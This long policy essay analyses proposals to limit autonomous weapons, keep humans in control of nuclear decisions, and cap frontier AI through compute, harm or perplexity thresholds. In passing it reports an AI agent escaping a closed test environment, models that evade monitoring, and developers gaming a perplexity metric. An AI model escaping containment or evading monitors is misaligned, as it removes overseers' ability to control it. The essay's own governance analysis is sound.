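In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modelled on the one banning blinding lasers. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that China left this out of its April 2018 position paper and defined the weapons very narrowly. A few days later the Chinese delegation nevertheless called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of campaign groups, asked for details, the delegation said China did not support a ban on developing or producing them. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day the delegation called for the ban.

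The fullest version of the definition is in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). An "unacceptable" weapon has these characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or has some other sufficient means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any time while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
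4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China suggested a legal instrument to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics".

No army is known to have such a weapon or to be planning one. An anti-personnel mine kills soldiers and children alike without a human decision, but it does not learn. Israel's Harpy drone, which China bought in the 1990s, finds and attacks targets by itself, but it attacks only radars and does not learn. A drone whose radio link is jammed may be impossible to recall, but its makers still want it to hit tanks rather than whatever is nearest. The closest match is probably a contagious germ, which spreads without control, kills indiscriminately and mutates, but the Biological Weapons Convention already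 bans germ weapons.

The fourth condition, that the weapon attacks regardless of the target, is the main reason few, if any, weapons would fall under China's ban. No commander wants such a weapon, because it would also attack his own troops. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add little to existing law on their use.

China had some reason to combine several conditions, since each one alone describes weapons that nearly every army owns, such as bullets, which nobody can call back once fired. But a ban could combine fewer conditions, for example by forbidding any weapon that chooses its own targets and that nobody can stop. Designers would then have to include a way to stop any weapon that chooses its own targets. Under China's version, they could leave that out and avoid the ban by giving the weapon a list of permitted targets.

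In July 2022, Canada questioned the first condition, lethality, because a ban confined to lethal weapons might allow non-lethal ones. China replied that lethality was not a problem, since the five conditions must be taken together, according to Acheson (2022) in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*. That reasoning is backwards. If a weapon must meet every condition to be banned, each added condition narrows the ban.

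China chose a more demanding precedent, the protocol on blinding lasers, in which governments gave up weapons that somebody was making. When they adopted it in October 1995, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army cancelled a laser project of its own that autumn. China's proposal supports the charge more clearly than any of the superpowers' drafts did on the first test, whether the power wanted what it offered to ban, since even radiological weapons had gone through field trials.

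### The weapons China called acceptable

Under China's definition, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the law of armed conflict. Each country would choose its own measures for such weapons. A jammed drone that hunts only tanks and cannot be recalled seems to be neither banned nor acceptable, because it does not meet all five conditions for a ban but is not under human control.

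Mexico complained in 1976 that the threshold in the environmental convention worked as a permission, although Article I did not state one. China's proposal comes closer to an actual permission because it labels a class of weapons acceptable, though with real conditions. A treaty that required every state to keep the power to suspend its autonomous weapons would be much stronger than the ban itself. China did not propose such a requirement and left the details to national decisions.

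### What the other military powers offered

In April 2018 France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law on fully autonomous weapons. Russia's position has changed least. Russia (2018) wanted to exclude existing highly automated military systems from the definition, and four years later its delegates still saw no basis for "restrictive regimes". They dismissed much of the concern about risks as emotional and preferred to discuss the weapons' advantages.

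The United States preferred voluntary measures. Together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, it proposed principles and good practices in 2022. When Switzerland said that such measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them, the American delegation replied that non-binding documents had previously helped develop the law of armed conflict. The United States also had weapons to protect. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

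France moved further, joining Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a 2022 proposal to outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Sweden, which had led the campaign for a wider seabed treaty, thus helped write one of the narrower texts on autonomous weapons.

Part of the European paper concerned weapons that nobody could use without breaking the law of armed conflict. Canada observed that states are already obliged not to use such weapons, so the text should say that they "must" not develop or use them, rather than "should" not. In 2023 the United States and several allies based draft articles on the same idea. It is hard to find a weapon that such a ban would cover. Even a drone that fires at anything warm could be used lawfully at sea or in a desert if the attacker knew that only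 enemy soldiers were there.

Restating existing law can still be useful, because governments disagree about how much human judgment the law requires, and an agreed text might settle some of those disagreements. It might also lead states to check that a weapon is lawful before buying it. But a power that accepted such a ban would give up nothing that existing law allows.

### The wider ban

A 2018 briefing by Stop Killer Robots lists Mexico and Pakistan among the states seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, and Austria joined them that year. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes a detailed proposal from ten states, most of them Latin American, for a new protocol prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons aimed at people, and any whose behaviour is not predictable enough.

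Suppose, for example, that an army sends out a drone that recognises and attacks enemy soldiers on its own, but an officer can recall it at any time.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Weapons that meet all five conditions | Allowed |
| Seven European states, 2022 | Lethal systems completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Probably allowed, under rules |
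| United States and allies, 2023 | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Allowed |
| Ten states, 2021 | Fully autonomous, anti-personnel and unpredictable systems | Forbidden |

Supporters of the wider ban had concerns that a rule about unlawful weapons would not address. Pakistan argued in 2022 that autonomous weapons make it easier to resort to force and favour the stronger side in an unequal war. Both objections would apply even to a drone that never hit a civilian. Mexico and Chile wanted binding law to cover a weapon's whole life, from design onwards, and to include ethics and human rights.

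The wider ban has its own difficulties. A drone that attacks tanks also kills their crews, so a rule against attacking people needs another rule about vehicles. Navies rely on guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few governments want to forbid those. Above all, a software change that no inspector could see can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. Kruzel's explanation of narrow treaties, that governments ban only what they can verify, applies better here than it did to bombs in orbit. But the powers have relied less on that argument than on the claims that existing law is enough and that the weapons are useful.

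### The review conference of November 2026

Outside Geneva, supporters of new rules win votes easily. In 2025 the First Committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will lists the United States, Russia and Iran as the states that requested votes on it. In October 2026 another such resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

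UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a legally binding agreement by 2026. Negotiations had not begun when the convention's review conference approached that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them and wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

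After a night of talks, the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They would work by consensus and did not commit to making the accord binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

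Reports differ on who was responsible for the lack of a treaty mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. China's position had become vaguer a year earlier, when China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum and stressed consensus but did not repeat its call for a ban.

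The third test is influence, and the critics have moved some governments. France went from rejecting new law to proposing some, and all 128 parties now have a deadline for producing a text. But no government has accepted a new obligation. In 1976 Mexico at least had a joint draft to amend, and other states secured a committee of experts and review conferences through it. In the current talks, a single power can block any text.

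The critics could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had begun to withdraw from the mine ban, citing defence needs and Russia's war against Ukraine among their reasons. A treaty without the main military powers can still shame them, but its own members may leave if a neighbour outside the treaty becomes dangerous.

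Delay matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for seabed weapons, which nobody was building. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale. Every year of talks gives militaries more time to fund these weapons and include them in war plans.

### The Biden and Xi statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence in their accounts of the meeting. The statement is political, so neither country is legally bound by it, and the two presidents did not agree on a definition of human control or a way to verify it.

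The decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a longer process. Satellites and radars scan for an attack, and officers judge whether a warning is real. Planners select targets and prepare options, the leader decides, and a communications network carries the order to the forces. The statement covers the decision but does not mention warning, targeting or the software that helps the leader decide.

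A program could wrongly classify a rocket as a missile attack, with 95 per cent confidence. A second program could then recommend three replies, and the president would have ten minutes to pick one. A human would control the decision, as the two leaders promised, but everything he knew about the situation would come from software. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. His judgment mattered at the warning stage, which the 2024 statement does not cover.

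France and Britain have promised more. Their policy is to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. The United States had joined them in that wording in 2022, so its statement with China was narrower than its own policy. It is not publicly known whether China refused the longer version or nobody pressed for it. American officials had asked China and Russia in May 2024 to match the allies' promise, and China's agreement to even the shorter one was a change.

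### Whether anyone wanted to automate the decision

There is no good evidence that either government wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Presidents do not readily give up their most important power, and the Chinese leadership keeps very tight control of its nuclear forces. The armed forces do want AI for the other steps. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the American commander of nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps analyse and interpret large streams of data. The commander's predecessor said in 2024 that it provided "decision advantage". On the first two tests, then, the promise looks much like a joint draft of the 1960s, because it forbids something neither side planned and still allows what at least one of them was already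 doing.

Some people have taken the idea of automating a launch seriously, though. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to send launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one they put into service left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American writers argued that the United States needed a similar system that used AI, because new missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war would have a reason to want such a system.

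### Mexico's resolution in the First Committee

Mexico took the subject to the General Assembly in 2025. Its resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies to that effect and to state that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the Biden and Xi statement and urges others to make similar ones, so Mexico was using the powers' promise as a first step towards a wider one.

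Mexico's delegate introduced the draft on 30 October and said it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The First Committee approved it the next day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

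None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six opposed it. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the text neglected other risks and the differences between countries' practices.

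The objection about benefits has some merit. Better software might recognise a false alarm sooner, and the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and reducing nuclear risks. Switzerland made a similar criticism but voted for the resolution. It abstained on a paragraph about malfunctions and AI "hallucinations" because it thought the text confused general computer faults with those specific to AI. That paragraph passed the committee by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions.

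Russia's reason is closer to what the old complaint described. Russia wants the nuclear powers to settle the question before other states take part, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their joint drafts. France and Britain voted against a resolution whose preamble noted their own policy. They could say that it demanded more than they had promised, but voting against it also kept other states from setting the terms.

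Mexico had already made concessions. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that it had lost much of its ambition. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate said that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back". Japan praised the revisions but abstained. Diluting the resolution did not win the critics the support of any nuclear-armed state, so they had less influence than in 1976, when the superpowers at least accepted amendments.

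A change of government in Washington explains part of the American vote. The administration that replaced Biden's in January 2025 was hostile to international rules on AI in general. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although the United States had voted for one on the same subject the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime".

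On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear states to ensure human control of all weapons and warned about AI in command and early warning systems, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the UN conference.

### What an early promise can do

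Defenders of the 2024 statement can argue, as Nixon did about the seabed, that a limit is easiest to accept before anyone has a reason to cross it. An early limit also helps here because a government would probably automate the decision to use nuclear weapons out of fear that a rival had done so and could strike faster. If both say early that they will not, each has a little less to fear and so a little less reason to automate.

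The promise may also restrain later leaders. A president who wanted an automatic system would have to break a public commitment to China, and officials who opposed the plan could cite it. The ban on bombs in orbit proved useful in this way in 2024, when Russia denied planning to break it rather than claiming a right to do so. But that ban is in a treaty with more than a hundred parties, and a sentence from a meeting between two presidents is easier to forget. Russia has also not joined the promise.

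The promise's main weakness is that it is hard to verify. The United States cannot inspect the software in a Chinese command post, nor can China inspect the software in an American one. Having an officer turn a key proves little if he always does so when a computer tells him to. Neither government can be sure that the other is keeping the promise, so it can reduce their fear only modestly. A wider promise covering warning and advice would have been even harder to check, but it would have given each side a basis for asking the other questions, such as whether a person must confirm an alarm before it reaches the president.

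## Limits on the most capable AI systems

The United States and China have not published a draft treaty, jointly or separately, that would limit the most capable AI systems, so there is no published text of theirs to judge. As of early December 2026, they have agreed only to talk. But governments, companies and campaigners have proposed limits, and some laws already contain thresholds that could be used in a treaty.

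### What governments have agreed so far

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. The White House and China's State Council then announced, in nearly the same words, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American version uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

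Neither Trump nor Xi accepted a limit on the most capable AI systems. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI as it was, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. In November they agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, but that would not restrict how capable the systems become. Optimists can cite the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban, although the two governments had by then been negotiating about tests for five years.

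Costa Rica and Spain led the United Nations negotiations that produced two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. The other is a regular dialogue among governments on how to govern AI. Neither can set limits, and both exclude military uses. The panel could still give countries that have no advanced AI industry a source of information other than the leading powers, something most parties to the Seabed Treaty lacked.

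The Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. The call, signed by more than 200 public figures, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but let them choose which ones. The organisers suggested some, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human authorization. Governments have reached no such agreement, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

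Britain has nuclear weapons but is a middle power in AI. It hopes for an agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

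The prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of drawing a line in the sand, but the guardrails do not specify where that line would be. Critics therefore have no threshold to attack, and it is unclear what a leading developer would have to give up. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), Britain presents itself as an honest broker. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

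### Where to draw the line

The simplest number to write into a treaty is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a 9 followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts a model as "frontier" above 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵, unless the developer can show that its model does not pose the risks the law targets.

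A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Very large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Governments could instead measure capability with tests or with a score such as the one OpenAI has proposed.

A rule about behaviour avoids numbers but depends heavily on its wording. Burnham warned about AI that builds itself "without human control". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI company, similarly wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Companies want to use AI to build better AI, and a red line in these terms would let them do so as long as a person supervised the work. The amount of supervision would then matter more than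 the ban itself.

Harm thresholds vary even more than compute thresholds. SB 53 covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

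| Basis of the limit | Example | Threshold | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Before and during training |
| Training compute | EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Before and during training |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | A score not yet chosen | During and after training |
| Behaviour | A red line suggested to governments in 2025 | Copying itself without human authorization | In tests or in use |
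| Harm | California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | By forecast, or afterwards |

### Rewriting the thresholds as permissions

Mexico's rewording of the environmental convention overstated the law, but rewording a ban as a permission quickly shows what its threshold leaves out. SB 53 does not forbid anyone to train a model. If a treaty used its compute figure to ban all training above 10²⁶ operations, however, Mexico's method would turn the ban into "Each party shall be entitled to train any AI system, however capable, with no more than 10²⁶ operations."

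This would leave free:

- most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world;
- any stronger system that developers learn to train more efficiently;
- thousands of copies of a permitted model working together, because the limit counts training and not use;
- specialised models for designing proteins or genomes, which need far less compute than a general model.

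The fact about the Claude models comes from Kaplan's article, as summarised in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). Kaplan added that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. Even so, a government that adopted this limit believing that it covered the strongest systems would already be wrong about several of them.

The limit would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the threshold in two years. The environmental convention did not have this problem, because the amount of rain needed to flood several hundred square kilometres has not changed since 1976.

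Mexico predicted then that governments would develop new techniques just below the forbidden level. There is no sign that this happened with weather modification, but it almost certainly would with AI. The limit would be only part of the cause, because compute is expensive and companies already have a strong reason to use less of it.

A much lower threshold would cover more systems. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's figure. The leading companies would have to give up their current way of building their main products. No government has adopted the draft.

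The harm limit sounds worse when restated as a permission: "Each developer shall be entitled to release a system that helps to kill up to 50 people in one incident, or to destroy property worth up to $1 billion." The limit would not cover a poisoning that killed 40 people and injured few others, a thousand separate thefts of $900,000 each, or a campaign of false information that decided an election without hurting anyone.

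This criticism is unfair to SB 53. California uses the definition to decide which risks large developers must assess and describe publicly, and murder and theft remain crimes at any scale. OpenAI's policy has a much higher threshold, but it states that the company's safeguards also address many less severe harms. A treaty that made such a number its only red line would be more open to Mexico's criticism, because there are fewer other laws on AI between states.

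Another weakness of harm thresholds is that nobody can count the victims before a system is released. The victim of an artificial flood could measure the water, but a treaty on AI systems would have to rely on forecasts, and the developer usually knows the system best.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed recent argument about limits is between companies. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, although they would help competitors judge the company's progress.

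A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate its perplexity, researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. They average −log *p* over a long text to get the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. If a model's perplexity is 2, its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit on perplexity is a minimum that developers promise not to go below.

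Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms. Davidmanheim (2026) reprints the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki wanted developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to name a concrete safety milestone they must reach before crossing it. One example of such a milestone was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

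OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, writing that limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people could loosen as safety methods improve. They also wrote that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

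*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called Pachocki's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since Pachocki had asked for a specific limit and a specific milestone. But until someone supplies the numbers, the proposal doesn't require any company to stop anything.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures too, but had three objections to using perplexity as a limit. The first was that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and this can greatly improve the model without changing its perplexity score.

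He used OpenAI's models as examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the score look worse without making the model less capable. The nuclear laboratories did something similar under the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 by testing large warheads at reduced yield. His remaining objection was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed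 to some recent incidents.

He proposed also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would address the o3 problem. Pachocki had mentioned "other measurements" from the start, so they fit his proposal fairly easily, and the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. One good argument for perplexity, from a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that a limit on compute alone would miss gains in efficiency.

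Davidmanheim raised a more technical difficulty. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, so that −log *p* sums to 700 for each. A company that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens gets a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,250 gets 0.56 and appears much closer to the limit or past it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove most of this difference, provided both companies used the same text. But small technical choices like this one determine who has to stop first, and an outsider might not notice them.

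### How far companies resemble the superpowers

OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, so they cannot make law, send inspectors or bind a competitor in China, and their own governments can overrule them. Competition law may also restrict what they can agree to. A promise between them would be much weaker than any of the Cold War treaties, which bound governments under international law.

They have also argued in public, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union settled their differences privately and then told other delegations that an amendment would upset the balance. Anyone could read Kaplan's objections twelve days after Pachocki's proposal and use them in a negotiation.

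The leading AI companies propose the measure, much as the superpowers drafted the treaties. They also hold most of the data needed to judge it and have a commercial interest in the result. For example, a careless comparison of perplexity would have made Anthropic look closer to the limit than OpenAI. That does not make Kaplan's examples wrong, but it is a reason to have someone outside both companies test their claims.

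In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. They also argued that developers should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. This permission was explicit, whereas Mexico had to infer one from the environmental convention.

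### Whether the leaders should draft the limits

One objection to leaving these limits to the leading AI countries is that a country with no advanced AI company can still be attacked by someone using a foreign model. In November 2026 attackers struck Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

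The leading developers would also have good reason to set the limit just above what their own products can do, or to forbid only things that no company could sell. A ban on helping terrorists make smallpox would be worth having, but OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors would give up very little by accepting it. If they presented it as control of advanced AI, the complaint made about the superpowers' treaties would be justified in this case.

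Many developing countries worry instead about being kept behind. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the BRICS group called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for developing countries to share in the technology. This was not a protest against both leading powers, since China belongs to BRICS, but it suggests that some governments might see strict limits mainly as a way to hold them back. A limit on capability would stop the leaders first, but an exemption for anyone with costly enough safeguards would favour rich companies.

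The best reply to the objection is that the leaders want what a serious limit would forbid. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The company says that it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. By contrast, the Pentagon had rejected bombs in orbit years before the Outer Space Treaty. A limit would be a real sacrifice, whoever drafted it, if it stopped the next generation of models, but not if it were set far beyond anything the companies could build for years.

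Only the countries where these companies operate can make them comply. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Yugoslavia had similarly concluded in 1976 that the support of the two superpowers was necessary.

Other countries also have some leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. Like the nonaligned states in the non-proliferation talks, such countries have something the leading powers need. In 2025 a group of researchers that included Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti proposed using this kind of leverage. Middle powers would agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, then use trade and export controls to press the leading powers to join. The plan is risky because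 Washington or Beijing could retaliate, but the middle powers might have more influence over a joint draft if they had agreed on their own terms beforehand.

Defenders of a narrow treaty can also argue that governments may broaden it later, as they did when they kept their promise to ban chemical weapons. But that took more than twenty years, and AI companies now release stronger models several times a year, so a promise kept that slowly would be of little use.

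### Clauses that would answer the objection

A treaty could begin with a clause stating, "Nothing in this agreement authorises the development or use of an AI system below the thresholds in Article I, or affects any other duty concerning it." The 1963 test ban had a similar safeguard for underground tests, but the environmental convention had none for small attacks. This clause should be the easiest to obtain, since the leading powers would lose nothing they were entitled to. It would answer the legal argument that a treaty permits whatever falls below its limits, but it would not stop a company from building the strongest system allowed.

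If a treaty commits its parties to widen it later, it needs to set a deadline and name the subject they must take up. The Seabed Treaty's promise of further talks was loosely worded and had no date, so the United States could set it aside in 1977. An AI treaty could instead require a decision within two years on, say, systems that conduct AI research without supervision.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, the nuclear powers wanted to extend it indefinitely. The other parties agreed, and obtained a commitment to complete the test ban negotiations by 1996, a deadline that governments met. This suggests that a short initial term would give other states similar leverage over an AI treaty, but a leading power might prefer to let the treaty expire.

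The thresholds must be easy to tighten. The parties to the environmental convention left its threshold unchanged at both review conferences, and an amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it. Domestic laws on AI are already more flexible. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure as methods improve, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also apply the extra duties to a model below that figure. Every year, a California agency must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, although the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

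Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, two-thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and their decision binds all parties. The majority must include most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. An AI treaty could use the same rule for a technical annex and take advice from the UN's scientific panel. The annex would need careful wording, because tightening a limit means lowering the number for compute but raising it for perplexity.

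The leading powers would resist this clause more than any other, since other states could use it to restrict the powers' own companies. As a compromise, the stricter limit could apply automatically unless a leading power objected publicly and gave its reasons. That would be weaker than the ozone rule, but stronger than a review conference that needs everyone's consent to change anything.

Finally, somebody must be able to establish the facts without the accused state's permission. The environmental convention's committee of experts is a useful precedent because no permanent member of the Security Council could stop it from meeting. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September gives other countries no right to investigate. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes it as a way for the two countries to handle AI incidents. The British plan comes closer,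 because it includes checks by independent experts, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute.

The environmental experts could only request information, which would not be enough here. To check a limit on perplexity, inspectors would have to run the model on text its developer had never seen. They would also have to examine how the model was trained, in case the developer had deliberately made the score look worse. Companies would worry that inspectors might expose their secrets, and governments that someone might steal a dangerous model during an inspection. Inspectors could reduce both risks by working at the company's premises and publishing only whether the model complied with the limit. If a government refused to let them in, they should be able to report the refusal to every party, as the environmental experts could report their findings.
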